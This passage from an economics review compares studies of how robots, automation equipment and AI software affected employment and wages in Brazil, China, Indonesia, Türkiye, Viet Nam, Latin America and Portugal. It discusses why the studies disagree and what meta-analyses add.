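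The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. Employment fell most in occupations involving data entry, filling in forms and tax compliance, and rose most in those involving decision-making, supervising production and operating machines. De Souza also calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that use information to act rather than process it. The estimates imply that employment falls by 4.6 per cent in occupations where no tasks use information this way, rises by a similar amount where all tasks do, and does not change where about half do.

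This last test partly overlaps with the main results. De Souza classified the tasks by comparing them with Wikipedia articles. The articles for using information include those on quality control, predictive maintenance and precision farming, while the articles for processing it include those on databases, archives and document management. The measure may therefore mostly separate factories and farms from offices, a difference that the main results had already shown.

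De Souza concludes that AI increased total employment in Brazil, but the method cannot establish this because, like the district studies, it compares more exposed groups with less exposed ones. The main analysis also controls for yearly changes common to each broad group of occupations, so it misses any effect that all production occupations share. If 100 packers become machine operators because AI makes the machines easier to run, employment in the more exposed occupation, machine operators, rises relative to packers, but total employment stays the same.

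The result also depends on the instrument. A comparison of occupations without the instrument shows almost no link between AI exposure and employment. De Souza suggests that developers wrote AI for occupations that were already declining, which would hide the gains. Two alternative instruments also gave gains of about 2 per cent, but a standard shift-share instrument gave only 0.8 per cent, and the evidence for that gain was weak.

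De Souza found no significant effect in 2003–2010, before AI became common, but the margin of error was about 40 per cent in either direction, too wide to detect an effect of 2 per cent. In a more precise check, the instrument did not predict employment two years earlier. The effect is statistically significant only when the data include years after 2017.

### Helping beginners run complex machines

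The gains went mostly to people aged 20 to 39 and to those without a high-school diploma. Workers in more exposed occupations had also spent less time with their employers on average. De Souza argues that AI supplies expertise that used to take years to acquire, so firms can hire less experienced people to run complicated machines.

A hypothetical plastics factory has ten moulding machines but runs only six, because it can find only six people who know from the look of a finished part when to change the temperature. Software that tells operators when to adjust the temperature lets the factory hire four beginners and run all ten machines. But if the factory had ten experts, it could use the same software to replace them with cheaper beginners as they left, without adding jobs. The software creates the most jobs where skilled operators are scarce, as Calì and Presidente suggested they were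 in Indonesia.

De Souza followed the same individuals over time to test whether AI brought in workers with lower earning potential. It did, and after accounting for this change in the workforce, de Souza found that pay rose slightly. This explains why average wages did not move. However, the individual records end in 2016, before the effect on employment becomes visible, so the results may not apply to workers who joined later.

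Experienced workers may lose from this change even if they keep their jobs. In a 2025 summary of an earlier version, with data to 2022, de Souza reported that AI lowered wages near the top of each occupation by about 2.8 per cent and did not significantly change those at the bottom. AI raised employment by about 2 per cent at first and by as much as 7 per cent after three years. De Souza also suggests that the new jobs may draw some teenagers out of school, which could leave them with fewer skills later.

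The Brazilian and Chinese studies measure different things, which may explain why the gains for less educated Brazilians seem to contradict the results of Xie and colleagues. De Souza counted jobs across whole occupations, including those at firms that bought their AI from a supplier, while Xie and colleagues compared the mix of workers at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. The Chinese technology may also have replaced manual work that Brazilian software only helped people do.

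### From prediction to generative AI

About 99 per cent of the AI software in the Brazilian register makes predictions. About 1 per cent is generative AI, which writes text or produces images, and 81 per cent of that is for management. De Souza estimated the effects of the two types separately. One standard deviation more exposure to generative AI lowered employment by about 1.6 per cent and raised workers' average age and experience. Predictive AI had the opposite pattern, with an employment gain of about 3.5 per cent that was not statistically significant. The generative AI estimate covers only the technology's first years, but it suggests that the balance between office job losses and production job gains could worsen as generative AI spreads.

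The register also becomes a less complete record as firms use more foreign AI. De Souza argues that Brazilian companies mostly use local software, citing the fact that imports made up only about 9 per cent of the computer services market, but that figure is from 2015. The register would not record a clerk's use of a foreign chatbot, or a technician's questions to it about repairing a pump, unless a Brazilian developer had built a program around it.

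Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, modelled imported AI in a Latin American economy where about half of workers are informal. When AI replaces formal workers in the model, cheaper AI reduces demand for them and pushes more people into informal work. When AI complements formal workers, cheaper AI creates formal jobs. The researchers assumed each case, so the model does not show which one is happening. They also cite a 2024 estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of jobs in the region, with only 2 to 5 per cent at serious risk of automation. These figures are based on how the technology might affect people's tasks and do not measure jobs lost or gained.

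The Brazilian results are a better guide to which kinds of jobs the AI systems of 2026 may cut than to how many. Data entry and form filling remain easy to automate, and newer systems can do far more of the surrounding office work. The production gains are a less reliable guide because they depend on a person needing to act on the software's advice. If the software can adjust the machine itself, the factory may no longer need the beginner it hired to do so.

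AI-guided robots and humanoid robots could also do the physical work. Announcements that factories have installed them do not measure their effect on jobs. Their tasks would also differ from those in the Brazilian study. In a garment factory, a robot that could feel cloth slipping and guide it under the needle would do the sewing operator's job, whereas iMachine mainly helps an operator keep a machine running.

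## Why the studies reach different answers

The table lists the main employment results from each country. The percentages are based on different changes, such as one more robot per thousand workers, a typical rise in exposure, or a firm's own purchase of machines, so readers can compare their directions but not their sizes.

| Country and study | Years | Technology | Unit | Change in employment | Who gained or lost |
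|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Freeman and colleagues | 2001–2012 | Imported robots | Adopting firms | Rose | Adopters gained market share |
| China, Lin and Li | 2005–2015 | Robot exposure | Cities | Factory jobs rose, service jobs fell | Graduates gained factory jobs |
| China, Giuntella and colleagues | 2010–2016 | Robot exposure | People with wage jobs in 2010 | −7% | Older and less educated people lost most |
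| China, Ma and colleagues | 2010–2016 | Robots imported by 2010 | Prefectures | Smaller losses when exports slowed | Managers with degrees gained |
| Indonesia, Calì and Presidente | 2008–2015 | Robot exposure | Plants | Close to zero | Production workers lost, other staff gained |
| Indonesia, Calì and Presidente | 2008–2015 | Robot exposure | Regencies | Factory jobs +6%, total +2% (not significant) | Educated workers' pay rose faster |
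| Indonesia, Ing and Zhang | 2008–2012 | Imported automated machines | Adopting firms | +12% | Production workers gained |
| Türkiye, Aytun and colleagues | 2014–2021 | Robot exposure | Districts | +3.3% | People aged 18–34 gained most |
| Türkiye, Aytun and colleagues | 2014–2021 | Robot exposure | People in factory jobs in 2014 | Fewer days of work | Those who changed occupation earned more |
| Viet Nam, Arias and colleagues | 2014–2020 | Robot exposure | Districts | +6 to 9%, less after allowing for earlier trends | Graduates gained, low-skilled workers lost formal jobs |
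| Brazil, de Souza and Li | 1997–2014 | Labour-replacing machines; tools | Local industries | −0.22%; +0.17% | People without a high-school diploma were most affected |
| Brazil, Rodrigo | 2000–2013 | Imported robots | Microregions | No significant change | Firms hired less often |
| Brazil, de Souza | 2003–2024 | AI software | Occupations | +2.2% | Production jobs rose, office jobs fell |
| Mexico, Serrano | 2006–2019 | Imported robots | Commuting zones | No significant change in four years | Average formal wages did not fall |
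| Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, Brambilla and colleagues | 2004–2016 | Robot exposure | Cities and states | Formal jobs −0.7% | Young people moved into informal work |
| Mexico, Faber | 1990–2015 | US robots | Commuting zones | Fell | Machine operators lost most |
| Colombia, Kugler and colleagues | 2009–2016 | US robots | Formal workers | No fewer years in formal work | Older workers and high earners lost more pay |
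| Bangladesh, BRAC University | 2024 | Garment machines | Production lines | −31% per line, with no comparison group | Helpers lost most |

Five factors could explain the different answers: the level at which researchers count jobs, the tendency of growing firms to automate, high returns to the first machines, export demand, and the kind of machine.

### The level at which researchers count jobs

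In Türkiye, Aytun and colleagues found that districts exposed to robots gained jobs, while people already working in exposed industries lost days of work. This is the clearest comparison because both results use the same years and robot counts. In Brazil, firms that imported labour-replacing machines kept about as many workers as similar firms, but local industries that imported more of these machines lost jobs. The pattern in China is similar, with gains at adopting firms and losses among people who already had jobs, although the two studies mostly cover different years.

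The pattern was the opposite in Indonesia, where employment hardly changed in exposed plants but grew in exposed regencies, perhaps because suppliers, new plants and local services hired. The measured effect on jobs can therefore be higher or lower when a study includes more than the firms that adopted the technology.

Studies of other countries show a similar but weak pattern. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies and converted each into a correlation between robots and employment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.013 for studies of firms, −0.012 for studies of industries and −0.036 for studies of local labour markets. It was 0.007 for studies of individual workers, so the losses among existing workers in China and Türkiye are not typical of findings elsewhere.

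Districts exposed to robots gained jobs in Türkiye and Viet Nam but lost formal jobs in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. The level at which jobs are counted cannot explain this difference. All three studies estimated exposure from each district's industries and used foreign robots as the instrument.

### Growing firms and growing places

French and Spanish data show that firms that are already expanding are more likely to automate. This could explain why simple comparisons of adopters with other firms, such as those by Ing and Zhang in Indonesia, find some of the clearest gains. The estimates collected by Guarascio and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, with an average correlation of 0.032 in ordinary regressions and −0.065 in regressions with an instrument. The evidence from Mexico is also consistent with it, since earlier employment and wages did not predict which zones imported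 robots first, and Serrano found no significant gain there.

The explanation fits less well with the district studies of Indonesia, Türkiye and Viet Nam, which used instrumental variables and still found gains. But local growth may bias district studies in the same way that firm growth biases studies of adopters, especially in Türkiye, where the gain came from car making, and in Viet Nam, where electronics companies were moving in from China.

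Selection can also hide gains. In de Souza's study of AI in Brazil, the gain appeared only in the instrumental-variable estimates, perhaps because developers wrote software for occupations that were already declining.

### High returns to the first robots

Calì and Presidente argue that the first robots save the most and so are the most likely to add jobs. Their own comparison of Indonesian plants fits this argument. The results from Viet Nam fit it in part, since the estimated gain rises when the most exposed districts are left out.

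*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) pooled 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and also found signs of diminishing returns. The average productivity gain was small at best, and the published results were strongly skewed towards gains. Only 22 per cent of the estimates came solely from developing or emerging countries.

The studies Schneider reviews disagree about where robots help most. Fu and colleagues found productivity gains in industrialised countries but not in developing ones, whereas Eder and colleagues found that robots contributed more to productivity growth in emerging countries. Almeida and Sequeira found that the effect was negative where robot use was lowest, strongest at intermediate levels and absent where robot use was highest. That would mean the first robots are not the most profitable, perhaps because a factory needs engineers and experience before it can profit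 from them.

Several cases in the table do not fit either. Giuntella and colleagues found job losses in China, and Brambilla and colleagues found them in Latin America, when robots were still scarce in both places. Türkiye's gains came from its most automated industry. Viet Nam was no longer an early adopter by the end of its boom. Arias and colleagues report that it had about eight robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 2022, close to the levels in Malaysia and Thailand.

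### Foreign customers for the extra output

An exporter can expand without taking sales from firms at home, so automation should add more jobs where factories sell abroad. Viet Nam fits this explanation best, because value added, exports and employment all grew faster in exposed districts. In China, studies of firms that automated found job gains during the export boom before 2012, while research that followed workers from 2010 to 2016 found job losses as export growth slowed. A pooled analysis, *The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (2024), found that new production methods had a more negative effect on jobs during crises, when extra output is harder to sell.

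But Ma and colleagues report that Chinese firms in places with more robots coped with the export slowdown by selling more at home, and that their foreign sales were no higher than other firms'. In Indonesia, exposed plants barely raised exports' share of their revenue.

The explanation is plausible but poorly tested, since neither the Mexican nor the Vietnamese study measured the elasticity of demand. To measure it, researchers would need each exporter's prices and sales from before and after it automated.

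### Machines that replace or assist workers

The best evidence that the kind of machine matters comes from Brazil, where labour-replacing machines reduced employment while tools raised it. The two Indonesian studies fit this pattern, since production jobs fell in plants exposed to robots but rose in firms that imported a wider range of equipment, including looms and knitting machines.

However, a broad label does not show whether a machine replaces workers. Computerised knitting machines were among the equipment associated with job growth in Indonesia, but sweater factories in Bangladesh that use them need fewer workers on each line. The effect on jobs depends on which machine or manual process the new machine replaced and whether the factory found more orders.

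The kind of machine does not easily explain why robot studies differ. Most use the same definition of an industrial robot and the same robot counts by industry, yet their results range from large gains in Viet Nam to large losses in China. Robots that weld cars may affect jobs differently from robots that place electronic components, but the counts cannot be used to test this well.

Undercounting robots may explain some of the extreme results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment* (Tier, 2022) describes research comparing IFR installations with customs records of robot imports. The customs figures were generally higher, and in Malaysia they were about 50 times as high. If the IFR misses many robots, dividing the change in employment by its count overstates the effect of each robot. This could help explain estimates such as 33 extra jobs per robot in Türkiye, although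 customs records can also include machines outside the IFR's definition.

### Small and large firms

Customs records from Türkiye show that large firms are much more likely to automate. But a firm that buys more robots does not necessarily add more jobs.

The most direct evidence on this comes from Portugal, a rich country. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, used records of nearly all private firms outside finance from 2004 to 2021. Portugal makes little automation equipment, so Tiedtke treated each firm as automating when it made its largest import of it, and compared the firm with others that automated later. The equipment included robots, computer-controlled machine tools, 3D printers, connected devices and data-processing machines.

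| Portuguese adopters | Change in total hours worked after five years |
|---|---|
| Small firms (1–49 employees) | +21% |
| Large firms (50 or more) | −25% |
| All firms, each counted equally | +10% |
| All firms, weighted by hours worked | −23% |

These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithms. Tiedtke treats the logarithms as percentages and so reports a gain of about 19 per cent in small firms and a loss of about 30 per cent in large ones. The paper's headline figure, a 17 per cent loss in all hours, is an average over the whole period after automation.

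The average firm can grow while total employment falls. Suppose nine firms with 10 workers each grow by 20 per cent, and one firm with 500 workers shrinks by 25 per cent. The average change is a gain of 15.5 per cent, but total employment falls from 590 to 483. A study that counts every adopter equally would report job growth.

Part of the split may come from how Tiedtke grouped firms, which was by their size in the year before they automated. A firm that grew from 45 workers in 2007 to 60 in 2014 and automated in 2015 counts as large, and it also serves as a comparison for large firms that automated in 2008. A firm that shrank from 60 to 45 over the same years counts as small. The large comparison group therefore contains extra firms that grew, which makes the earlier large adopters look worse, and the small comparison group contains extra firms that shrank, which makes the earlier small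 adopters look better. Weighting by hours in the year before automation can cause a similar error.

Tiedtke obtained similar results with other definitions of firm size and found no effect with randomly assigned adoption dates. These checks make it less likely that grouping alone explains the results. Bisio and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy, but they used the same statistical method.

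Evidence from poorer countries is indirect. In Tanzania and Ethiopia, large manufacturers raised productivity but added few jobs, while small ones hired many people. That resembles the Portuguese pattern, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of automation. In Colombia, the two versions of the study by Kugler and colleagues differ on whether large or small firms fared worse, and neither covers robots that Colombian firms bought themselves.

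If adopters in China and Indonesia follow the Portuguese pattern, their total employment could have fallen despite the gains reported for the average firm. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with each firm weighted by its workforce in one early year, the same year for all firms.

### Exporters and foreign-owned firms

In Portugal, employment rose at adopters that did not export and stayed the same at adopters that exported, the reverse of what the export explanation predicts. Size may be the reason, since exporters tend to be larger. When Tiedtke split both groups by size, small firms grew and large firms shrank whether or not they exported. The same was true among both multinational and domestic firms.

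In Viet Nam, foreign-owned firms' share of employment rose in exposed districts, but this does not show that automation led these firms to add more jobs. Some were new factories that would have hired people even without robots.

Automation at customers' factories also affects exporters. US robots reduced employment in Mexican zones with assembly plants, while Chinese cities that supplied parts gained factory jobs when European factories automated. An average for all exporters would combine these opposite effects.

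### Skilled and routine workers

Differences between groups of workers are more consistent across studies than changes in total employment. Educated workers did better than others in exposed places in China, Indonesia and Viet Nam. In Latin America, young people and those with only a secondary education were the most likely to end up in informal work. The pooled estimates show the same tendency, with average correlations of 0.032 for non-routine jobs and −0.097 for routine ones.

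There are important exceptions. Routine and non-routine factory jobs grew by similar amounts in Türkiye. In Brazil, tools and AI software both raised employment among people without a high-school diploma. Portuguese adopters increased the hours of less educated, blue-collar and routine manual workers the most. The large firms among them cut the hours of scientists, engineers and other technical professionals more than those of any other occupational group.

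The type of machine may explain some of these exceptions, since some equipment helps inexperienced operators and some replaces them. But Tiedtke found the shift towards less skilled workers for every type of equipment, although the estimates for robots and 3D printers were imprecise. Robots were a small part of Portuguese automation, so these results are weak evidence about factories that install many of them.

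### What pooled estimates add

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies and can test for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour certain results. The usual test checks whether less precise estimates lean more in one direction, as they would if researchers had left weak or unwelcome results unpublished.

Tier pooled 2,438 estimates from 32 studies and, like Guarascio and colleagues, found no clear relationship between robots and employment. The two collections draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, instead counted how many of 127 studies supported each effect of technology. They found more support for job creation than for displacement, but were careful not to conclude that the net effect on employment was positive.

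| Review | Evidence from developing or emerging countries | Publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues, employment | Roughly one estimate in eight | Tested, no clear sign |
| Tier, employment | Few papers | Tested, none found |
| Schneider, productivity | 22% of estimates | Tested, strong bias towards gains |
| Hötte and colleagues, several outcomes | None, by design | A count of studies cannot correct for it |

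Guarascio and colleagues do not state how many of their estimates came from emerging countries. The figure of one in eight, or about 80, is a rough calculation from the averages and spreads they give for each group of countries. A more recent review by Terzidis, Brakman and colleagues (2025) includes 397 estimates of technology's effect on employment but covers only advanced economies.

An average correlation close to zero does not mean that robots affect few jobs. The formula for each correlation is

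r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty), and df is roughly the number of observations. An estimate two standard errors below zero gives a correlation of about −0.20 with 100 observations and −0.02 with 10,000. The correlation measures how closely employment follows robot use, not how many jobs each robot adds or removes. An average can also be near zero because job gains in some places cancel losses in others.

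The average was slightly higher in emerging countries (0.021) than in developed ones (−0.022). SUERF's *Robots shoring patterns and employment* suggests this may be because firms in lower-income countries have less need to save on labour. That fits Vietnamese exporters that automated for quality, but not the Chinese firms that bought robots after minimum wages rose. The difference was also less consistent when Guarascio and colleagues allowed for other features of the studies. Results for the EU were then about the same as those for emerging countries, while results for the United States were worse and those for other developed countries were better.

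Average wage effects are equally small. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) pooled 2,468 estimates and found no economically significant effect for any group of countries or workers. It found little publication bias, except that studies of the United States favoured negative results. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 2,586 estimates. *Robots vs. workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) used a much smaller sample of 195 estimates and found a bias towards negative wage results, but the estimated wage effect was negligible after correcting for it.

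Maloney and Molina (2020), in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing in the Developing Countries, Too?*, compared countries directly, using census data from around the world. In advanced countries, robots explained 25 to 50 per cent of the jobs lost in manufacturing. In developing countries, machine operators and assemblers grew in number and as a share of the workforce, and robots probably contributed. Mexico and Brazil showed early signs of polarisation, in which middle-skilled jobs decline relative to low- and high-skilled ones.

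Maloney and Molina suggest that companies moving production to developing countries bring robots and hire operators at the same time. If so, the jobs come from the new factory, and robots may still reduce the number of people it needs. Their comparison also predates most of Viet Nam's robot boom, when machine operators were among the workers who lost formal jobs in exposed districts.

Other pooled evidence is less encouraging for poorer countries. *The effects of product and process innovation on employment* found that new production methods had a more negative effect on jobs in developing countries and in manufacturing, while new products generally added jobs. New production methods include much more than robots, but they are closer to what most factories in these countries are adopting.
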